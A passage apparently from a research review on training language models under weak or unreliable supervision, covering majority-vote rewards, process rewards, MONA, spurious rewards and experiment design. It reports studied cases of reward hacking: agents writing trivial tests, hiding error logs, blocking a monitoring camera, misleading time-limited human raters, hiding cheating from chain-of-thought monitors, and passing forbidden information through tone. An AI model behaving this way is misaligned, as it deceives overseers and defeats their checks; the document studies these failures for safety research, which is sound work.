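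Although the averages match, JURY-RL also did worse than correct answers on the hardest maths. On AIME 2024, the larger Qwen model scored 11.3% with voting, 13.8% with JURY-RL and 18.3% with correct answers, so JURY-RL closed only about 35% of the gap between voting and correct answers. Its average matched because it scored higher on other tests, especially one of general knowledge.

One comparison in the paper casts doubt on small differences between runs. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the majority answer even after a failed proof and report that this did worse than plain voting, by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. But rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is the same as plain voting, so the gaps must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. For both Qwen models, the gap is larger than JURY-RL's advantage over voting.

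The outside check also makes mistakes. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, though this was higher than the 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to steps such as translating the problem into Lean, which can prove only the statement it receives. The method also needs a check for every question and works only where a program can express the problem formally. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses tools to check votes, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before it gains more support.

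A model may be able to check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had models build arithmetic expressions that reach a target number and then judge whether they had succeeded. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgement and reward accuracy dropped, but the accuracy then recovered and the true reward kept rising. One small model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

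### Drawing out knowledge or passing on mistakes

A weak supervisor works best when the student already has the ability and only needs to learn when to use it. Rahman and colleagues tested this by changing how a Llama model was trained before reinforcement learning. The original model failed to generalise with few questions, wrong labels or self-generated rewards. It succeeded in all three settings after further pretraining on maths and training on worked reasoning. Training on final solutions to the same questions, without the reasoning, did not help. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly assumes in its theory that the strong model has already learned the features relevant to the task.

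A student learns its supervisor's mistakes when they are easy to imitate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. A human bias that follows a simple rule could therefore do more harm than a larger number of irregular errors. This risk is especially high in self-supervision because the student already makes the supervisor's mistakes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the majority answer to a complex question may reflect a systematic bias.

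Longer training can turn the first outcome into the second. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its theory that a student should not train too long on weak labels.

Several methods try to use only the trustworthy part of the supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* checks whether the strong model can already answer a question before using a weak label, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when agreement is strong. Neither test can catch mistakes the model makes confidently every time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still had no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

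A few correct labels can help show whether a model has improved on its supervision in a particular experiment. With a separate supervisor, the most informative cases to label are those where the supervisor and student disagree. If the student is usually right in a random sample of these cases, it has surpassed its supervisor. A model supervised by a vote among its own answers has no separate supervisor to compare it with, so the labels should go to questions on which its answers are nearly unanimous, where a wrong majority answer would otherwise go unnoticed.

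## Changing what the supervision is about

A reward given after every episode, without mistakes, can still measure something other than the result the designer wants, as when the restaurant owner measures leftovers. In these experiments, the experimenter keeps the true reward the same and changes what the evaluator scores.

### Totals and delegated goals

Amodei and colleagues proposed distant supervision in 2016 for tasks where scoring decisions one at a time takes too much work. The supervisor instead states a fact about many decisions together (for example, that sentences contain at least one noun on average) or writes rough rules that each produce many unreliable labels.

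An accurate total doesn't show which answers are right. If a supervisor reports that exactly five of a model's ten answers are right, 252 sets of five fit the report. The total also gives GRPO no training signal, because all ten answers receive the same score. An experimenter would have to compare the totals of several batches or estimate which answers deserve the credit.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent sets a few broad goals and hands them to sub-agents. The top-level agent receives the true reward, perhaps only rarely, while each sub-agent receives frequent artificial rewards for completing its part. People then need to judge only the top level. They acknowledged in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's goals, just as that agent may not serve the user's.

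Vezhnevets and colleagues built a system of this type in *FeUdal Networks* (2017). A manager network set directions, and a worker network earned extra reward for following them. The system did well on Atari games with rare rewards. But the worker also received the game's score as reward, so the experiment doesn't show how a worker behaves when it is rewarded only for following directions.

Distant supervision is used today mainly in forms other than the one proposed in 2016. The reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for example, is a kind of total, since one number covers every step of a long answer. A direct test of the original proposal would compare two runs with the same number of supervisor hours, spent on individual scores in one run and on totals in the other.

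### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Suppose a model works out 12 × 15 in three steps: 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 5 = 50, and 120 + 50 = 180. The last two steps are wrong, but the mistakes cancel and the answer is right. An outcome reward gives the whole solution a 1. A process reward scores the steps separately, as 1, 0 and 0. A network that learns to predict such step scores is called a process reward model.

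Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but getting few mistakes in the working required either labels on individual steps or a reward model that imitated such labels.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition math problems. They then used reward models to pick one solution from many for each problem. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on outcomes. They did not train the solver against these scores, so they did not test what happens when a model can learn to exploit the step scores.

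Gupta and Joshi report mostly discouraging results from several later studies that tested this. In one study, a process reward model became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. In another, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training, so much of the gain came from wording rather than better logic. A third used a process reward model's scores to reward whole answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. Testing a reward model in advance may not reveal the problem, because one that withstood deliberate attacks still failed in training.

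*PRIME* (2025), which found the loss of accuracy, also tried to remedy it by updating the process reward model throughout training, using the correctness of final answers. The solver then learned about 2.5 times as fast as with outcome rewards alone. But this method needs final answers that a program can check, so it doesn't help on tasks where nobody can judge the outcome.

Experiments that compare rewarding steps with rewarding outcomes also tend to change more than the form of the reward. A ten-step solution needs ten judgements instead of one, and people get some of them wrong. By one estimate in the survey, about 20% of the labels Lightman's team collected are wrong. To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter would have to match the two runs for labelling effort and error rate.

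### Rewarding a plan before anyone sees the result

Scoring each step does not stop an agent from using early steps to make later rewards easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut this link. Their method's full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it changes what each action is trained to maximise:

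ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without waiting to see what happens.

In one of their environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent writes ten tests for a Python problem, and another language model scores the tests for correctness. The agent then writes a program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Nobody scores whether the tests cover the whole problem. The table shows the incentives with invented numbers.

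| Tests written | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, so it favours easy tests by 0.4. MONA trains that step only on the reward for the tests. Both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training doesn't push the model towards easy or thorough tests. The quality of the tests therefore depends on the model's existing tendencies and on what the overseer thinks to reward.

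Both methods used the same rewards, which makes this a clean comparison. Over ten seeds, the ordinary agent earned more training reward by writing trivial tests, while the MONA agent's programs did better on a hidden set of good tests. Unusually, the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. The team did this to leave room for improvement and believes it affected how the model explored.

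MONA does not prevent cheating that fits into a single action. In the same environment, the agent could write a program that lists the expected output for each test. The protection also depends on the overseer ignoring real outcomes. In a task about loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by having a frozen model finish the task and then scoring its decision. The agent learned to steer the frozen model, and the cheating returned.

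The drawback is that an agent cannot learn good strategies its overseer fails to appreciate. The team gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, playing a move that top players at first took for a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to find that move because an overseer would have seen no reason to approve it.

The test-writing experiment provides little evidence about the size of this cost, since the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating. A small grid world is more informative. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, and planning further ahead made cheating more likely. A better test would include tasks whose best strategy looks bad to the overseer at first. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would try closer monitoring first.

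### Showing the evaluator only part of what happened

Judging outcomes can also go wrong when the evaluator cannot see all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies this problem. In a simple case, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can write its command to discard any error messages, which makes a failed installation look successful.

Suppose the evaluator believes that 90% of clean logs come from working installations and rates them accordingly.

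| What happened | Log | Evaluator's rating | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Clean | 0.9 | 1 |
| Installation failed, errors shown | Errors | 0 | 0 |
| Installation failed, errors discarded | Clean | 0.9 | 0 |

Discarding the errors raises the rating of a failed installation from 0 to 0.9. A more sceptical evaluator would not remove the incentive to hide them. If half of all installations fail and the agent always hides the errors, only half of the clean logs come from successful installations. A well-informed evaluator would then lower the rating to 0.5, which is still higher than the 0 for a failure with visible errors. Hiding errors improves the rating as long as real successes produce the same log, so the evaluator needs to see more, such as the command itself.

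Scepticism also lowers the rating of installations that worked. An agent might then print pages of reassuring detail to raise its rating, even if this slows the job down. Lang and colleagues call the hiding "deceptive inflation" and reassurance that makes the work worse "overjustification". They prove, for their model of the evaluator, that if training on such ratings produces a policy that is not optimal, the policy must show at least one of these faults. A designer who knows exactly what the evaluator saw can sometimes infer the true reward, but in other cases several rewards fit the same ratings.

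An agent can also restrict what its supervisor sees. In Farquhar's grid world, a camera ends the episode when it detects a box dropping into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, which scores 0.90 if it takes 10 steps. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score 1.70, even if this takes 30 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

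Limited time has a similar effect on human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

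Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome of an answer before they rate it, so that flattering but bad advice gets a low score. Farquhar and colleagues object that rating by outcomes rewards agents for manipulating those outcomes over several steps. They would rate actions by their expected results, before the outcome is known, and address flattery in another way. The two proposals address different kinds of cheating, so an experiment that contains only one kind will favour the method designed for it.

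### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and this text sometimes includes plans to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, presents reading the chain of thought as a promising way to catch reward hacking, because checking agents' actions by hand is unlikely to scale. An obvious next step is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The reward then depends on what the model writes about its actions as well as on the actions themselves.

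Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The table gives the changes during that run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
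| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% figure refers to terms, not shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

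The penalty may not have caused all of this. Models change in many ways during training, and this one might have mentioned its shortcuts less as they became routine. An accident in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how easily a change can be attributed to the wrong cause. An agent had to summarise each loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the correct decision always matched it, so knowing it helped the agent decide correctly. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

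The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the team reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still avoided mentioning it and still passed it on through tone. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Google has some protection against this mistake, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view. Google takes this as evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison is useful, but Google did not set up the two runs as an experiment, and other differences between them could matter. With one run of each kind, chance could also account for some of the difference.

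A planned experiment would change only the penalty and repeat each condition with several seeds.

| Condition | What the grader sees | Penalty for detected shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Program | No |
| Penalty on the program | Program | Yes |
| Penalty on both | Program and reasoning | Yes |

The difference between the last two conditions shows the effect of letting the grader read the reasoning. The condition without a penalty shows how much the reasoning changes without one. The tasks should contain planted loopholes, like those in the text games of Roth and colleagues, so that shortcuts can be counted without relying on the model's own account. People who don't know which run an answer came from could then judge whether its reasoning mentions the shortcut, because a keyword search would miss mentions if the model had only changed its wording.

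The KL penalty also has to be the same in every condition. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding one led models to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. Reasoning can therefore become misleading even when no grader reads it.

OpenAI ran a deliberate experiment of this kind before Google's accident. It penalised a coding agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in the agent's reasoning. With enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. This deliberate experiment makes Google's interpretation more believable than Google's own two runs could.

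Some developers now reward only a model's actions, not its reasoning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes reinforcement learning of this kind, which is meant to avoid teaching the model to fool whoever grades its reasoning. But an earlier stage of the same training had the model imitate examples that included reasoning, which also puts some pressure on how it reasons. An experimenter who wants a run with no such pressure has to check every stage of training, including those before reinforcement learning.

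## Ruling out false success

A model can improve a great deal under weak supervision even when the supervision contributes almost nothing. The best-known demonstration is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
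| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers recovers 83% of the gap between the untrained model and the model trained with correct rewards, but 35% of the gap when the baseline is the coin-toss run. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with either coin-toss rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

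When a coin toss decides the reward, GRPO's updates cancel out on average. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than the reward, and researchers disagree about what it was.

### Clipping

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers (eight in Shao's main runs). Clipping removes the incentive to move a word's probability more than about 20% from its value when the model wrote the batch. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore restrains unlikely words more than likely ones, and that random updates strengthen whatever the model already tends to write as a result.

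Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Coin-toss rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the scores of two Llama models by more than 20 points each. Rewarding the word "python" also improved the Qwen model, but that reward destroyed performance in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where code-like answers were nearly always wrong.

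This is good evidence that training strengthened an existing habit, but the evidence that clipping was responsible is weaker. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, they saw no reliable improvement over 650 steps. However, repeats with other seeds were erratic, and some reached high scores. In contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words in their runs of the same model.

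They also calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than their repeated runs, because under random rewards the ordinary updates cancel out over time, while a small push in a constant direction adds up.

### Test questions seen in pretraining

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had memorised MATH-500, so they gave it the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any of the questions.

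Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the pretraining data, explains the gains on MATH-500.

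The completion test makes contamination of MATH-500 hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems were a different kind of task, with long decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate on familiar benchmark questions with changed numbers, which recall of answers alone cannot explain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) located a switch from reasoning to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it needs to show.

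### Model strength

Chen and colleagues think that random rewards help models that are already good at the task, regardless of model family. A Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with coin-toss rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although its training data may well have included the test questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder questions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models still improved.

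This evidence has gaps too. Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and the teacher of the Llama model that improved show contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation may explain its gains. Shao's team did see the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improve with random rewards, though more slowly.

The accompanying theory gives a formula for how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If *c* of 16 answers are right, the average loss is *c*(16 − *c*)/16, which is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. In both cases the loss equals all the signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average none is left. The theory can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

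Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the three groups used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations also overlap, since Wu and colleagues rely on clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. A more decisive test would use competition problems written after the model's release, with the same style and difficulty as MATH-500, and compare training with and without clipping over many seeds. The groups do agree that a model's pretraining can produce large gains that have little to do with its reward, which is enough to change how people should run experiments.

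### When eight questions are enough

Rahman and colleagues studied when learning from weak supervision carries over to new questions. They tested small training sets, wrong labels and self-generated rewards on Qwen and Llama models, in maths, science and graph puzzles. They made only one update per batch of answers, which largely rules out clipping as an explanation for their results.

Their main diagnostic is the saturation step, the point at which the training reward has almost stopped rising:

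saturation step = first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run

If the reward peaks at 0.90, the run saturates when it first reaches 0.891. The search leaves out the last 50 of the 496 updates. The table shows the saturation steps for training on eight questions.

| Domain | Maths-specialised Qwen | General Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 302 | 170 | 55 |
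| Science | 268 | 161 | 61 |
| Graph puzzles | 150 | – | 29 |

The maths-specialised Qwen model made nearly all of its gain on MATH-500 before step 302, and at most 1.5 points came later. Llama reached its highest training reward much sooner than Qwen but gained only about a third as much on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues interpret Qwen's slow rise in reward as learning and Llama's fast rise as memorising eight answers.

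The saturation step is a useful warning sign but does not rank models reliably. The general Qwen model saturated earlier than the specialised one, yet gained more on MATH-500. On one of the two graph puzzles, Llama saturated at step 29 and gained 10.1 points, slightly more than Qwen did. The measure also depends on the highest reward in the run, so it can be calculated only after training ends.

Qwen's 29.7-point gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that training on eight labels is effective, because a larger model from the same family gained 21.4 points on the same test when rewards were assigned by coin toss. The specialised Qwen model's 10.5-point gain on a set of hard science questions, after training on eight maths questions, is more persuasive.

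With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and domain did about as well as with correct labels. Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, began to get worse at 50%, while Qwen kept its gains on maths and science with up to 70% wrong. The 70% figure may be somewhat too high, because the wrong labels were the model's own most common rejected answers, and Zhu and Kang found that some labels of this kind are right.

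Self-generated rewards, which tend to collapse in long runs, held up only for the maths-specialised model, and only with majority voting.

### Answers that the reasoning doesn't support

The models that failed differed from those that succeeded in what Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, right or wrong. A model that works its way to 12 and then gives 15 as its final answer is unfaithful even if the answer key has 15. When training repeats the same eight questions, a model can earn the reward by memorising the final answers. Low variety does not explain the failures, since Llama's answers on maths were more varied than Qwen's.

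On maths, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's were faithful. On science, nearly all models were highly faithful, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal, so faithfulness alone does not predict success. Variety among only the faithful answers was the measure that matched the results in all three domains. Language models judged the answers, and pairs of judges agreed reasonably well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for one pair and 0.65 for another, where 1 is complete agreement).

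### Changing one model instead of comparing two

Qwen and Llama differ in their pretraining data, architecture and later training, and any of these could explain why one learns from eight questions and the other does not. Rahman and colleagues therefore took a single model, Llama3.2-3B, and varied two parts of its preparation. They pretrained some copies further on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of maths. They then trained each copy to imitate solutions to the same 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final solution. Finally, they trained every version separately with eight questions, with 70% wrong labels, and with majority voting.

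| | Imitated final solutions | Imitated full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | Flat or worse in all three settings | Modest gains with eight questions and with voting |
| Further maths pretraining | Modest gains with wrong labels only | Largest gains in all three settings |

The table shows the effect of the reasoning across each row and the effect of the pretraining down each column. Because everything else about the model stays the same, this design supports a causal conclusion that comparing Qwen with Llama could not. The results also count against the idea that extra computation explains the result, since 52 billion tokens of pretraining achieved little without the reasoning examples.

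The experiment shows that preparation matters, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is the reason. Although faithfulness rose in the successful versions, the reasoning examples also contained about four times as much text as the final solutions and taught the model to work at greater length. The pretraining documents could also have included test questions, so a completion test like Wu's would be worth running on these models. The experiment also covered only one small model on maths.

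### Checks for an experimenter

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what studies of unreliable verifiers should report. If a study followed this list, its training curves would show most of the false successes above.

The random-reward control must use the same model, prompt and clipping as the main run. Its training reward stays near 0.5 whatever the model learns. If its test score still rises alongside that of the weakly supervised model, the weak reward can account for only the difference between the two scores. When a model is only learning the answer format, its test score jumps in the first few dozen steps while the share of answers that the checker can't read falls.

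The untrained model's score needs the same scrutiny, because it depends on the prompt and formatting. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with coin-toss rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that removing the standard chat formatting gave the untrained model much of the gain that training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step.

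Experiments need **several model families** because a result that depends on one model's pretraining often disappears in a second family. If performance rises under every reward in Qwen but only under correct rewards in Llama or OLMo, this suggests that the Qwen result depends on pretraining. The second model must be able to learn from correct rewards, since otherwise its failure to improve under weak ones isn't evidence about the effect of pretraining.

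Fresh test questions reveal contamination when correct rewards beat other rewards by more on them than on older questions. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On the 2025 problems, written after its training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a larger set of new questions would be better. The completion test is easy to add, but a low score doesn't prove that a model has never seen the questions.

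Repeating a run with different seeds matters most when some runs succeed and others fail. If five runs end at 70% and five at 0%, the average curve settles at 35%, though no run did. Plotting each run separately avoids this.

The full-supervision run should continue until its own test score levels off. A shorter run may end before a collapse. Chen's Llama model was up 11 points at step 100, but without clipping its training collapsed around step 150. A short run can also hide the value of more labels. At the step where the eight-question runs saturated, runs with far more questions were usually doing little better, but on science the larger sets scored higher later. If the training reward saturates within 100 steps while the test score stays flat, that suggests memorisation, and more training is unlikely to help.

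**Results for each problem** can show losses that don't appear in the average. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems half the time before training, and afterward solves six every time and four never. Its average rises from 50% to 60%, but it can no longer solve four of the problems. A sign of such losses is that the score for single attempts rises while the score for solving a problem at least once in, say, 16 attempts falls. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

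A paper should report the final checkpoint's score beside the best one's, and a large drop from best to final is a warning sign. Picking the best checkpoint can also make noise look like progress. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 30 checkpoints will be about four points too high on average, even if training did nothing.

Gupta and Joshi also ask for the verifier's exact version and settings, and for a separate description of the program that grades the final test. In one audit they cite, four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways. If the training verifier also grades the test, a model that learns the format the verifier accepts appears to get better at maths. That apparent improvement shrinks or vanishes when a second program regrades the saved answers. Gupta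 and Joshi also advise against treating the variety of a model's answers as a sign of healthy training. In Chen's experiments, variety fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases.

These checks take a lot of compute. Two model families, three rewards (correct, weak and random) and three seeds make 18 runs. Shao and colleagues report that each run took 24 hours on eight processors, so 18 runs would take 3,456 processor-hours. A team without that much compute would do better to use smaller models, as Rahman and colleagues mostly did, than to drop the random-reward runs or the second model family.

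## What a result must show to count as evidence about alignment

A model whose test score rises from 40% to 64% after training on poor rewards has learned something about the task. The score doesn't show whether the model would tamper with a scoreboard or cut corners when unmonitored. The table lists six claims that an experiment with weakened supervision might support, roughly from weakest to strongest.

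| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent learns the task from weak supervision | A higher true reward on new questions than the labelled-data-only and random-reward runs, in more than one model family |
| It uses a cheap signal as evidence and drops it when it stops tracking the true reward | A signal that the agent can alter, alongside a true reward that it can't |
| It behaves equally well where no one checks | True rewards for checked and unchecked episodes that the agent can tell apart |
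| This holds as agents grow more capable than their supervisors | The same result with one supervisor and a series of stronger and stronger agents |
| It holds with human errors | Rewards from people working under realistic limits, and a final judgement from people without those limits |
| The training does no harm to conduct elsewhere | Tests of unrelated conduct before and after training, and a comparison run without the faulty reward |

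A model's behavior outside the training task is somewhat separate from the other criteria, because training could damage the model's general conduct even if it did everything right on the task.

### A score that the agent can alter

In 2016, researchers hoped that an agent that rarely received rewards would protect signals that were easy to obtain, because tampering with them would spoil its best source of information. A simple game shows what a test of this hope must include.

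Suppose an episode lasts ten rounds, and in each round the agent pulls one of two levers. One lever earns a real point every time and the other earns nothing. The game picks the good lever at random for each episode. A display shows the running score. The agent can also press a button, without penalty, that makes the display rise by 2 every round whatever the agent does. On 5% of episodes, the agent receives its real total as a reward. On the rest, it still sees the display but receives no reward.

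| Policy | Average displayed score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the display and switch levers if it doesn't rise | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Press the button at once and choose a lever by chance | 20 | 5 |
| Watch the display for one round, then press the button | 18.5 | 9.5 |

An agent that presses the button at once can no longer tell which lever is good, and it loses 4.5 real points. But an agent that waits one round can tamper without losing any. Similarly, most of the models that Egashira and colleagues trained with occasional true rewards did the sums correctly and still triggered the false reward. The game should swap the levers at an unannounced round, so that the agent always has some use for an accurate display and tampering puts real points at risk throughout.

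The episode needs several rounds because ordinary training reinforces a policy only for the reward in its own episode, not for keeping a signal accurate so that someone can learn from it later. In a one-round game, an agent would have no reason to protect the display, so the experiment would not test the 2016 argument.

Five runs would separate the possible explanations.

| Run | Reward | Display | Purpose |
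|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Real score on 5% of episodes | Alterable | Find out whether the agent uses and protects the display |
| Honest display | Real score on 5% of episodes | Tamper-proof | Measure what a trustworthy display is worth |
| No display | Real score on 5% of episodes | None | Measure what rare rewards achieve alone |
| Display as reward | Real score on 5%, displayed score on the rest | Alterable | Confirm that an agent can find the button |
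| Full supervision | Real score on every episode | Alterable | Find the best score this training can reach |

The experimenter should record the real score in every episode, how often the agent presses the button, and in which round it does so. It also helps to change the display at random in some test episodes. If the agent's choice of lever doesn't change when the display does, the agent isn't using the display.

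The agent must also stop trusting the display when it fails for some other reason. To test this, the experimenter can reverse the display halfway through training so that it rises for the wrong lever. Without the unannounced swap, an agent that still trusted the display would average 0.5 real points, an agent that ignored it would average 5, and an agent that had worked out the reversal would be back at 9.5. Recovery will take time because 95% of episodes carry no reward, and the chance that 20 in a row carry none is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. A short bout of tampering early in training therefore means little.

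The result would support the claim if the agent in the main test earned nearly as much as the one with the tamper-proof display, rarely pressed the button, and recovered after the reversal. It would count against the claim if the agent often pressed the button and its real score suffered. Two other outcomes would be inconclusive. If the agent rewarded for the displayed score never learns to press the button, rare presses in the main test may only mean that the button is hard to find. If the agent in the main test does no better than the one without a display, it never learned to read the display.

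A language model might also avoid the button because it was trained on stories about cheating. Researchers can check for this by adding episodes in which the display starts out broken and the same button repairs it. An agent whose goal is to get the information should press the button in those episodes and leave it alone in the others.

*Countdown-Code* comes closest to this test because its models can rewrite the program that checks their answers. But that program supplied the reward throughout training, so altering it could earn the models more reward. An adapted version could let a model run the editable check without limit but give no reward for passing it. Reward would come only from the exact check, applied to one puzzle in twenty.

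Even a clear success in the lever game would be limited evidence, because the agent there cannot alter the real score, while a capable agent may be able to fool a careful evaluator too. A harder version would also let the agent falsify some of the rare rewards.

### Conduct where no one checks

In the basic experiment, each prompt includes a randomly assigned line saying whether anyone will check the answer. A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the model behaves equally well in both conditions. If a model behaves properly on 90% of 500 checked prompts and 90% of 500 unchecked ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 3.7 percentage points in each direction. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

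Models may also pick up cues that the experimenter didn't intend. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from AISI, added different opening lines to the prompts of a model that had learned to cheat. Lines suggesting that it was being tested reduced its misbehaviour more than lines asking it to behave well. The effect is worth looking for in other experiments, but it isn't yet proven, because the differences were small and the team tested only two models.

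### Agents that outgrow their supervisors

An experimenter can test whether a result holds as agents improve by keeping the supervisor fixed, training agents of several sizes, and comparing weak with full supervision at each size. If the gap between them widens as the agents get larger, a good result with the smallest agent is little evidence that the method will work with more capable ones.

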